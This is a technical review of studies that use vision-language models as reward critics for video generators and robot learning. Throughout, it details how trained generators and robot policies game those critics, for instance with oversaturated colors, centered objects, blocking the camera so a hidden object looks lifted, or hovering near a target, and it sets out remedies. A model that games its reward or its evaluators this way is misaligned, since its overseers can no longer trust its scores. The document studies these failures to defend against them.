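$$w_j = \frac{e^{g_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{g_\ell}}, \qquad g_j = h(\bar r_j - \tau_j) + \beta\,\big[S(\mathbf r_j) - S(\mathbf r_{j+1})\big]$$

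The first term of $g_j$ rises as the group's average for that score, $\bar r_j$, rises relative to a threshold $\tau_j$. The second term compares how unevenly this score and the next one in the list are distributed among the clips, and the constant $\beta$ controls how much the comparison matters. $S$ measures the unevenness, and is 0 if all the clips score the same and 1 if a single clip has all the points. A score that no longer separates the clips therefore loses weight, although its weight never reaches zero.

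TaRoS may help with saturation but make a rare false positive more damaging, a weakness the paper doesn't test. $S$ measures whether the clips' scores differ, not whether the differences are correct. If three good clips score 0.1 and one clip that fools the critic scores 0.9, $S$ is 0.69. TaRoS would then treat the critic's score as highly informative and could give it more weight.

#### Did TaRoS produce better videos?

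TaRoS scored slightly higher on VBench than fixed weights did when both used the same critic. The totals were 79.84 against 79.46 with VideoAlign, and 80.56 against 79.72 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. VBench is an automatic benchmark that wasn't used in training, so these figures are better evidence of improvement than the rise in VideoAlign's own scores.

Sixty-five people also compared the results. Each watched 20 pairs of videos, with one video from a generator trained with TaRoS and the other from the original Wan. For visual quality, they preferred the trained generator in 52% of responses and the original in 17%. For motion, the shares were 48% and 19%. This is good evidence that training improved the videos. It doesn't show whether TaRoS itself helped, because the raters never compared it with fixed-weight training. The study also didn't ask about physics.

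Li and colleagues also argue that Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a less biased critic than VideoAlign. They scored 2,000 real videos grouped by subject, expecting videos of different subjects to be about equally good. VideoAlign's scores varied by up to 56% of the average, compared with 3.4% for Qwen's. But a critic that gave every video the same score would show no variation, and many VLMs call nearly every video plausible, so Qwen's low variation could also mean that it isn't sensitive to differences in quality.

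### Artifacts in still images

The kind of damage depends partly on what the critic measures. The most systematic comparison concerns still images, so it can't show exploits that involve motion. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with different rewards:

| Reward | What it measures | Typical effect on the images |
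|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Vivid, oversaturated colors |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt asks for | Simpler scenes with the objects in the center |
| ORM, a fine-tuned VLM | Whether the image matches the prompt | Simpler scenes with the objects in the center |
| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both of the above | More balanced scores, but colors still oversaturated |

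Both effects plausibly raise the score without making the image more realistic. A model of human taste scores bright colors higher, and a detector can find a large object in the middle of a plain scene more easily than a small one in a crowd.

The trained generators also produced artifacts with every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To see why the rewards allowed this, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images made from the same prompts, where only one image in each pair had such an artifact. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs (53%), which is close to chance. ORM gave both images the same score in 149 pairs. Training on a reward that can't detect bad anatomy doesn't push the generator to correct it.

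This shows that the rewards overlook artifacts. It is less certain that the training made artifacts more common. When GPT-4o judged the images for realism, all four reward settings improved the smaller generator, raising its score from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. With the larger generator, HPS lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and Grounding DINO lowered it to 0.52, while ORM and the combined reward raised it. Gaming probably explains the losses, but some of the artifacts may be faults that training failed to remove.

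#### A reward against artifacts

Hong and colleagues respond with ArtifactReward, a VLM asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They used about 200 labelled images to refine the wording of the question automatically. The clean image received the higher reward in 161 of the 202 pairs, and two pairs tied.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised GPT-4o's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 for the smaller generator and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the larger one. Aesthetic scores fell, which fits with the colors becoming less exaggerated. This evidence comes from other AI judges. GPT-4o wasn't used in training, so its scores are separate from the reward, but it may overlook the same artifacts as ArtifactReward. ArtifactReward still preferred the flawed image in 39 pairs, or 19%, so with longer training the generator could learn to produce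 flaws that ArtifactReward misses.

For video, one would expect similar damage within single frames, such as oversaturated color or duplicated limbs.

### Training the critic to avoid extreme scores

TaRoS and ArtifactReward add to an existing critic, whereas Lian and colleagues changed how the critic learns. They did this to correct a weakness described earlier: the usual training doesn't limit how much the scores of good clips can differ. The usual loss for a pair of clips is $-\log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $r_i$ is the score of the better clip, $r_j$ is the score of the worse one, and $\sigma$ again converts the difference into a probability.

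SoliReward adds pairs of clips that people both passed, and treats each pair as a tie:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(r_j - r_i)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Lian and colleagues don't treat two failed clips as a tie, because one could be much worse than the other.

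A group of two bad clips and two good ones shows why the tie loss can help. Suppose an ordinary critic scores the bad clips −2 and the good ones 2 and 6, with the 6 due to an incidental feature. The good clips' advantages are 0.30 and 1.51, so training mostly promotes the incidental feature. If the tie loss brings the good clips' scores to 2 and 2.4, their advantages become 0.90 and 1.09, and training promotes both clips about equally.

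The benefit shrinks once every clip in the group is good, because GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation, which enlarges the small score differences again. SoliReward deliberately makes the scores of good clips more alike, which is the situation Li and colleagues warn about. The two remedies could work against each other late in training, and neither paper tests them together.

#### Cleaner labels

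The critic also learns from more consistent labels. As described earlier, annotators agreed more often when they passed or failed one clip at a time than when they chose between two. SoliReward uses 250,000 training videos labelled this way and forms comparisons by pairing any passed clip with any failed one, even if their prompts differ.

This uses data from prompts that have only one video, and accuracy stays about the same as with pairs from a single prompt. But if videos of calm lakes pass more often than videos of gymnasts, the critic may learn to score lakes higher. A bias toward a subject mostly cancels out in GRPO, which compares clips from one prompt, but the critic would still reward a generator for making the requested scene calmer.

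#### Similar accuracy, different training results

Lian and colleagues trained the video generator HunyuanVideo separately on scores from three versions of the critic. The critics were almost equally accurate on labelled videos, but the resulting generators were quite different. The last two columns show scores from VBench2, which rates how faithfully the videos show people, and VideoAlign, which rates motion. Neither scorer was used in training.

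| How the critic was trained | Critic's accuracy | Human fidelity after training the generator | Motion quality after training the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator not trained | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Ordinary pairs | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Pairs, ties and a pass/fail loss | 78.3% | 0.883 | 0.115 |

The pass/fail loss in the last row trains the critic to sort clips into two classes. It reduced the average gap between the scores of good and bad clips by about a fifth, and Lian and colleagues suggest that this made the critic worse at ranking clips of similar quality. The table is direct evidence that a critic's accuracy on a fixed set of videos doesn't predict how useful it will be in training.

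Another result is harder to explain as gaming. When the researchers trained HunyuanVideo on VideoAlign's motion score, that score reached only 0.161, but training on SoliReward raised it to 0.330. The generator trained on VideoAlign continued to produce videos that had deformed bodies and violated physical laws. Since its score was still far below what the generator could reach, that run looks more like slow learning than gaming.

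The outside scores make SoliReward's gains more credible than a rise in its own score would. But both are still automatic, and VideoAlign is itself a VLM critic. Neither specifically tests physics, although SoliReward is meant to measure physical plausibility among other qualities. A blind human comparison of the generators in the second and third rows would show whether the ties made a visible difference.

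### Combining VLM scores with real footage

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoForge*, trained a generator of first-person video and measured it partly on qualities that it received no reward for. The generator receives a first-person image and an instruction such as pouring coffee, and optionally a picture from another viewpoint. Its reward has four parts:

- **Goal completion** covers whether the person carries out the task and whether the last frame matches a picture of the finished task.
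- **Scene consistency** covers whether the surroundings stay the same, with a penalty for details copied from the target picture.
- **Temporal causality** covers whether the motion is physically plausible and whether each change has a visible cause, such as a hand grasping an object before it moves.
- **Perceptual fidelity** compares the clip with real footage, using PSNR, FVD and LPIPS. The last of these measures how different two images look, using the features of a neural network.

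VLMs judge whether the task, the scene and the motion are right. Each part of the score is meant to penalize cheating that the others miss. For example, the generator could learn to skip the task and show the target picture as a still image. The last frame would match perfectly, and a still image breaks few physical laws. But the clip would lose points because nobody performs the task, the surroundings come from the wrong picture and the result has no visible cause. These penalties prevent the cheating only if the VLMs notice the faults and the parts that penalize them have enough weight, since a high score can still compensate for a low one in a sum.

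The training method, GRAFT, also limits the influence of extreme scores. It converts each reward $R$ into a value between 0 and 1:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \text{clip}\left(\frac{R - \mu}{Z},\, -1,\, 1\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ and $Z$ are the average and standard deviation for clips made from the same inputs. Training moves the generator toward clips with $r$ above 0.5 and away from those below it. The four ball clips would get $r$ values of 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. The cap reduces the false positive's effect on training, but the generator still moves toward it and away from the three correct bounces.

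A more important protection may be that the search for high-scoring clips is short. In Shen and colleagues' setup, a frozen copy of the generator makes six clips for each of 2,000 sets of inputs, and the critics score only these 12,000 clips. If the generator develops a new way to fool the critics during training, it therefore earns no reward for it. In GRPO, the critics keep scoring new clips from the generator as it changes, so training can reinforce any trick that raises the score.

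#### Gains on measures outside the reward

The researchers compared the generator before and after GRAFT on 100 clips that weren't used in training:

| Measure | Part of the reward? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to real frames (DINO) | No | 58.92 | 61.25 |
| Match to the text (CLIP) | No | 38.05 | 39.30 |
| Structural similarity to real frames (SSIM) | No | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Error in motion (lower is better) | No | 3.92 | 2.83 |
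| PSNR | Yes | 22.87 | 24.08 |
| FVD (lower is better) | Yes | 218.72 | 182.25 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | Yes | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The most relevant result is the 28% drop in motion error, the difference between the movement in the generated video and that in the real one. A generator that gamed the VLMs with still clips, or with smooth but wrong motion, would be unlikely to reduce this error. Motion error also doesn't depend on a VLM's score, so a critic that misses the same errors as the reward can't have produced the gain.

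However, the unrewarded measures aren't fully independent of the reward, because a video that comes closer to real footage in PSNR and LPIPS will usually also have a higher SSIM and DINO score. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the comparison with real footage and not from the VLMs. Shen and colleagues found that removing any one of the four parts of the reward made the results worse, which suggests that the VLM scores did contribute. Extra training without any reward also did less well than the full method, so the gain isn't just due to longer training.

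They also tried applying a reward designed for single images to each frame separately. This made the videos worse than no refinement, with an FVD of 231.60 compared with 218.72. Like the frame-by-frame quality measures described earlier, such a reward can't detect an impossible order of frames.

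## Tests where a robot or simulator shows what really happened

When a robot carries out a plan, researchers can check the result directly, such as whether the cup is on the shelf, without relying on anyone's opinion of a video. A convincing clip can't fool this kind of check, but most of the experiments so far didn't have one. Execution also lets researchers compare the critic's score for a behavior with a measure of how well the robot actually did.

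However, a success rate measures the whole chain from video to movement. When a refined video leads to a failed grasp, the fault could be in the video, the software that turned it into robot actions, or the control of the arm. A video with an obvious error in the background could still lead to a perfect grasp. A small gain in task success therefore shows how much the refinement helped the robot, but the videos may have improved more than that gain suggests.

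### Does refining the video help the robot?

Soni, Venkataraman and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *VideoAgent*. Their baseline, AVDC, generates a video of the task from the robot's first camera image and an instruction. It then estimates how each part of the image moves between frames and calculates the robot's actions from that motion. VideoAgent refines the video before the robot moves.

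The refinement uses a training method called self-conditioning consistency. Besides the usual noisy video, VideoAgent's model receives an earlier generated attempt, and it learns to produce the correct video from both. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat f(\hat x, x^{(t)}, t) - x^{(0)} \big\rVert^2 + \mu\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \hat f(\hat x_1, x^{(t)}, t) - \hat f(\hat x_2, x^{(t)}, t) \big\rVert^2$$

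Here $x^{(0)}$ is a demonstration video, $x^{(t)}$ is the same video with noise added, and $\hat x$, $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ are generated attempts. The first term trains the model to turn a flawed attempt into the demonstration. The second term, weighted by $\mu$, trains it to make its corrections of two different attempts agree. When generating, the model takes its own last video as input and produces a new one. In a published example, AVDC's video loses a colander after the second frame and leaves a banana on the table, while the refined video keeps the colander and puts the banana inside it.

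The model learns these corrections from demonstrations, not from a critic. The VLM, GPT-4 Turbo, only determines when the corrections stop. It checks each version for coherence, adherence to physical laws and task completion, and the robot executes the first version that passes.

Soni and colleagues tested the system on 11 tasks from MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, with 75 attempts at each task:

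| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No refinement (AVDC) | 19.6% |
| Refinement, with a VLM deciding when to stop | 22.3% |
| The same, with the VLM's verdict as an extra input to the refiner | 23.8% |
| The same, with the VLM's written feedback as an extra input | 26.6% |
| No refinement, but a new video whenever the robot stalls | 43.1% |
| VideoAgent trained further on its successful attempts, with a new video whenever the robot stalls | 53.7% |

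The basic refinement added 22 successes in 825 attempts, all from one task. Successes at closing a faucet rose from 9 to 35 out of 75, while successes on the other ten tasks combined fell from 153 to 149. The faucet improvement is too large to be luck, but there is no sign of a general benefit. Soni and colleagues say that VideoAgent outperforms the baselines on every task, but in their own table it does worse than AVDC on four, including opening a faucet.

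The gain in iTHOR, a simulated home in which an agent searches for objects, was similarly modest. The success rate rose from 31.3% to 34.2%, or seven more successes in 240 attempts. It rose slightly in all four types of room, but chance could easily explain a difference this small.

#### What did the VLM contribute?

The best evidence that the VLM provides useful information comes from its written feedback. When the refiner received comments on what was wrong and how to fix it, it produced about 35 more successes than the basic version, a larger gain than refinement alone gave over AVDC. As a control, training a refiner on comments about unrelated videos would show whether the gain depends on the content of the comments.

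The VLM's verdicts needed adjusting before they were reliable enough to stop the loop. On 36 generated videos that people had also labelled, 35% of the videos GPT-4 Turbo accepted were bad. Soni and colleagues then changed the prompt to penalize false positives more heavily. This cut that share to 8%, but it also lowered the share of good videos the VLM accepted from 89% to 58%. That is a sensible trade for a robot, because rejecting a good video means another round of generation, while accepting a bad one leads to a failed attempt.

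Checking the real scene again helped far more than checking the generated video. AVDC's success rate more than doubled when it generated a new video from the current camera image each time the robot got stuck. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because replanning also gives the robot extra tries. But a new camera image shows where objects really are, which a VLM can't learn from a generated video.

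Soni and colleagues also refined videos of real robots but didn't test them on a robot. People accepted 64% of 50 refined videos as realistic, compared with 42% of 50 from AVDC. These videos came from a different dataset, so the 22-point gain can't be compared directly with the three-point gain in simulation. Still, the two results show why a large improvement in how videos look shouldn't be used to predict task success.

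### Revising a plan for stacking cubes

Chi and colleagues report both plan correctness and task completion for the cube-stacking loop described earlier, in which a VLM planner revises its steps after a critic comments on imagined frames. After two rounds, the share of correct plans had risen from 1/3 to 8/9, and the share of completed tasks from 0 to 4/9.

These fractions suggest only nine trials. If so, at least four of the eight correct plans failed when executed. Even if the revisions had no effect on task success, a gap as large as 0 versus 4 successes would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The 89% is the share of correct plans, although parts of the paper describe it as task success, which was 44%.

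The result is encouraging evidence that the critic can check plans, since it seems to have helped the planner put the steps in a workable order. It is weaker evidence that the critic can judge physics, because a plan can list the right cubes in the right order and still fail when the gripper tries to place one on another.

### When a VLM's score is the only reward

The remaining experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The critic scores the robot's actual behavior instead of a generated video, so a world model's errors can't distort its scores. But the critic can still make mistakes, and over thousands of attempts the robot can learn to exploit them.

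In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) made this test unusually hard. The robot began with random actions and had no demonstrations, and its only reward was a critic's estimate of its progress. There were 40 tasks, most in four simulation suites and a few on a real robot arm.

The researchers built their own critic, SOLE-R1, by training the 8B version of Qwen3-VL. At each step it receives the goal, the first frame, the most recent frames and its previous estimate. It describes what has changed and whether the change helps achieve the goal, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100. This score becomes the reward after clipping and scaling.

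The robot reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks when SOLE-R1 provided the rewards, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

#### Perceived and true success

For each task, Schroeder and colleagues plot perceived success against true success. Perceived success is the highest progress the critic reported in an episode, averaged over episodes, and true success is the same average for the real reward. A policy with low true success can end up in either of two corners of the plot:

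- If perceived success is high, the policy has found behavior that the critic mistakes for progress. This is reward hacking.
- If perceived success is also low, the critic can tell that the robot is failing, but its scores don't guide the robot toward anything better. Schroeder and colleagues call this a signal-limited failure.

Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were reward hacking, while most failures with SOLE-R1 were signal-limited. The plot may exaggerate the hacking because it bases perceived success on the highest score in each episode. One frame scored too high can make a whole episode count as a perceived success, even if the policy received little reward overall.

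A review of individual episodes points the same way, however. Schroeder and colleagues examined 100 attempts by hand and gave each failure one main cause:

| Main cause of the failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as a latch releasing | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
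| Saw a success that didn't happen | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The paper's main text lists the first three categories as the recurring errors of all the models, but the fourth is the largest for GPT-5 and Gemini. These critics mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. A policy can learn to produce both situations, for instance by moving the gripper to block the camera's view.

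SOLE-R1's typical errors waste training time, but they don't teach the robot to fake success. For example, if the critic misses the moment when a button goes down, the robot gets no reward for pressing it and may keep tapping or hovering.

#### Why was SOLE-R1 harder to fool?

The training data seems to matter most. To get examples of failure, the researchers inserted random actions into successful simulated demonstrations and recorded what happened. For real videos, they played short sections backward, so the robot appeared to undo its progress.

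Removing the simulated failures and keeping only the reversed videos substantially increased reward hacking. The critic began to reward a gripper for hovering near its target. Removing the general training on space and time also increased hacking. Removing the written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, so more failures became signal-limited.

This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that VLMs are biased toward "plausible" because they learn mostly from footage in which nothing goes wrong. It is also better evidence than a comparison between different companies' models, because the versions share a starting model and differ in what the researchers removed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the newest models, and their successors may be harder to fool. But resistance to hacking is not enough for learning, since SOLE-R1 still fell short of 50% on 16 tasks.

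### A policy that earns rewards without succeeding

The maze experiment showed that a generator got worse, but not whether the VLM's scores rose. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) shows both worse performance and rising VLM scores for a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg.

The 8B version of Qwen3-VL scored the robot's behavior 1 if the task was complete and 0 if not. The policy's reward kept rising during training, but the robot never put the nut on the peg in any of five runs. The model often gave a score of 1 while the robot was still picking up the nut.

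This problem is hard to see from the VLM's error rate on unfinished attempts. On clips from demonstrations of the task, the VLM wrongly accepted only 5.3% of the unfinished ones, but it accepted just 0.6% of the finished ones, so it was about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished attempt as a finished one.

Gumbsch and colleagues made this example harsher than their other experiments by querying the VLM at every step. An episode has up to 100 steps, so a policy has many chances to collect a false reward. In their main experiments, they query the VLM once, at the end of each episode.

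#### Rewriting the critic's instructions

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the question that the VLM receives. It works before the robot starts learning:

1. A person labels each frame of a few successful demonstrations, usually three, according to whether the task is complete at that point.
2. Software cuts each demonstration into clips that end at every possible frame. Most of these clips show an unfinished task.
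3. A second VLM sees examples that the critic got wrong and writes a new instruction.
4. The system keeps the new instruction if it scores better on the clips, and repeats this 100 times.

The score is the share of unfinished clips that the critic rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips it accepts, which makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognizing success. An instruction to reject every clip would almost maximize the score, so the researchers run the whole search ten times and keep the best result.

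| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The rewritten instructions removed every false positive on these clips. The critic recognized success more often in two tasks and less often in the other two. For the square nut, it now misses 14 of 15 successful clips.

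On the simulated MetaWorld tasks, training policies with the new instructions raised success by up to 40 points over the original instruction. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, success came close to the rate reached with the true reward. On a real arm lowering a lid onto a pot, the policy matched one trained on the true reward and, after about 100 episodes, was 20 points ahead of one trained with the original instruction. Because the VLM's weights never changed, this is good evidence that rewording the instruction can by itself undo much of the damage a critic does.

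It is weaker evidence that the critic understands the task. The instruction for the coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, which exists in the simulator but not in a real kitchen. One version of the instruction for closing a box also requires the robot to lift the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. Both requirements match the demonstrations, because a search over only three demonstrations can't separate true rules from coincidences.

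The clips also don't include the failures that matter most for gaming. They all come from successful demonstrations, so an "unfinished" clip shows a robot on its way to success. A policy that learns by trial and error will do things no demonstrator would, and a false-positive rate of zero on these clips doesn't show how the critic will score those actions.

### Rewards that worked on real robots

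*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result for VLM rewards. It introduces a benchmark of 2,831 real-robot episodes, each with a human-checked score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete), and two critics trained on a separate set of about 45,000 episodes.

Public robot datasets contain mainly successes, so the researchers had to create failures from them. One method is to keep the video and change the command. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows success at that task, but only partial progress on "place the pepper on the shelf" and none on "clean the pot". The other method is to cut a successful video short. The first method is clever because a critic can't judge success from the video alone and has to read the instruction.

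Their 8B critic came first among 22 VLMs, with an average error of 0.67 points on the five-point scale. The average error was 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google trained for robotics.

Lee and colleagues then used three kinds of reward to improve a policy on a real robot arm. The policy had already learned from demonstrations of other tasks and rarely succeeded at these two. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

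| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With RoboReward as the only source of reward, the arm's successes in 20 trials rose from one to ten with the monkey and from two to 16 with the drawer. It achieved these with real objects, so the critic was clearly rewarding something close to the task. RoboReward's lead over Gemini is probably real too, although 20 trials of a trained policy can't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated. Lee and colleagues call Gemini's improvement on the drawer minimal, which understates a rise from two successes to nine.

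Three examples show how Gemini went wrong:

- The gripper missed the drawer's handle and collapsed to one side, leaving the drawer shut. Gemini gave it 5 out of 5.
- The robot pulled the drawer open, and Gemini gave it 2.
- The robot was still holding the monkey in the air above the towel at the end, and Gemini gave it 5.

When the researchers asked Gemini to describe the first video, it correctly listed the objects on the table, including the label on a can of green beans. It then wrongly reported that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. The model described the event that usually comes next, as it did with the dolphin that hung in the air. The second example would slow learning, while the other two would teach the robot that a missed handle or a hovering toy is good enough.

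#### Does a more accurate critic give a better policy?

Lee and colleagues argue that a critic's accuracy predicts the success of policies trained on its rewards. In simulation, they trained policies on rewards from several stages of a critic's training, and the critic's accuracy correlated strongly with the policy's success (0.83). The ranking of RoboReward and Gemini on the real robot is also consistent with this claim.

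In other experiments, however, models that rank high on the RoboReward benchmark worked poorly as rewarders. GPT-5 is third on the benchmark, but policies often fooled it in the SOLE-R1 tests. RoboReward, which ranks above GPT-5, did even worse in those tests, with almost no success outside MetaWorld. It also produced no meaningful success in Gumbsch and colleagues' MetaWorld experiments.

Some of this may come from using RoboReward outside the conditions it was built for, since it learned from real footage and scores finished episodes, while the SOLE-R1 tests were mainly in simulation. The starting policy may also matter. One that already succeeds one time in ten gives the critic real successes to reward, while one that begins with random movements mostly produces failures that the critic might reward by mistake. But Gumbsch and colleagues also started from demonstrations, so this can't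 be the whole explanation.

The correlation of 0.83 probably holds best when the critics differ widely in accuracy and the robot's behavior resembles that in the benchmark. It justifies avoiding a critic that scores badly, but not trusting one just because it scores well.

### Asking the VLM only at selected moments

VLMeg, another reward system for robot training, leaves the VLM unchanged but limits when the system queries it. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that VLMs are poor at scoring every step but good at comparing images.

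The researchers adapt a video generator to the task with three to five demonstrations. Before each episode, the generator takes the robot's first camera image and produces a video of the task going well. While the robot works, a small network compares each new camera image with the last part of that video. If no image is similar enough, the episode earns no success reward and the system never queries the VLM, GPT-5.5. Otherwise, the system sends GPT-5.5 the most similar image, along with the first camera image and the last frame of the generated video. GPT-5.5 outputs 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not.

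Early in training, few episodes get that far. The robot therefore also earns a reward at each step for following the generated video:

$$r_t = r_{\text{expl},t} + 10\,R_{\text{succ}}$$

Here $r_{\text{expl},t}$ is the reward for resembling the video at step $t$, and $R_{\text{succ}}$ is GPT-5.5's verdict on the episode.

The choice of image mattered in a small test on closing a faucet. The VLM judged every image correctly with reference pictures and 42% of them correctly without. In a second comparison, it made no mistakes when the arm was close to where a demonstration would put it. When the arm was in an unusual position, the kind a policy produces when it explores, the VLM accepted 20% of successes and 20% of failures, so its answers did not distinguish between them.

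VLMeg beat five other VLM-based rewards, including RoboReward, on all 12 MetaWorld tasks. Those rivals didn't receive the extra reward for following a video, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of asking the VLM selectively. The researchers' tests with parts removed are more useful:

- Without the VLM, the policy could earn a high reward by copying the arm's movements without moving the object.
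- When the VLM judged the last image of each episode instead of the selected one, its verdicts were less accurate and the robot succeeded less often, despite more calls to the VLM.
- Without the reward for following the video, successes were too rare for the robot to learn efficiently.

The first result is this section's clearest case of a VLM preventing gaming instead of causing it. The reward for following the video is itself a proxy, and a robot can exploit it by making the right arm movements without touching the faucet. The VLM could detect that the faucet hadn't moved. Each check covers a weakness of the other, because a policy now has to look like the demonstration and also pass the VLM's check at that moment.

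On a real arm, VLMeg learned to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube. Its success rate rose during training, and people had to step in less often. Liu and colleagues say this help brought the robot closer to states the VLM could reward. RoboReward had trouble telling near misses from successes, and the policy trained with it did not improve reliably despite the same kind of help. The experiment shows that a VLM can replace the person who labels each attempt, but it does not show that the robot can learn these tasks without human help.

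The selection rule also has a weakness. Because the system selects the image most like success from the entire episode, a robot could put a cup on the shelf, knock it off again and still receive the reward, even if the VLM judges that image correctly.

### What a success check can miss

A true success check is still a formula or a person's judgement, and it covers only what its designer thought to measure. In the experiment with the lid and the pot, the robot already holds the lid, and the "true" reward counts an attempt as a success if the gripper comes within 2.5 centimeters of its target horizontally and 3.5 centimeters vertically. An attempt would pass even if the lid had tilted or slipped in the gripper. Gumbsch and colleagues report that their critic matched the true reward, but both figures measure only the gripper's position.

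Most of these checks also measure only the final result, not how the robot reached it. A robot can slam a drawer shut, or scrape a cup along the wall before putting it on the shelf, and a yes/no test of the final position passes both. VideoAgent's further training keeps every successful attempt, so it would train on a slammed drawer just as it would on a gently closed one. If the critic's score doesn't account for force either, comparing perceived with true success won't reveal the problem, because both rates will be high.

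Simulated tests are also limited by the physics programmed into them. If a simulated cup can't break, no experiment there will show that a policy breaks cups. Schroeder and colleagues warn that even their more robust critic does not replace robot safety mechanisms, and that physical robots need outside constraints, monitoring and validation. A fuller test would record contact forces and the state of nearby objects as well as the cup's final position, and would count a damaged cup as a failure wherever it ended up.
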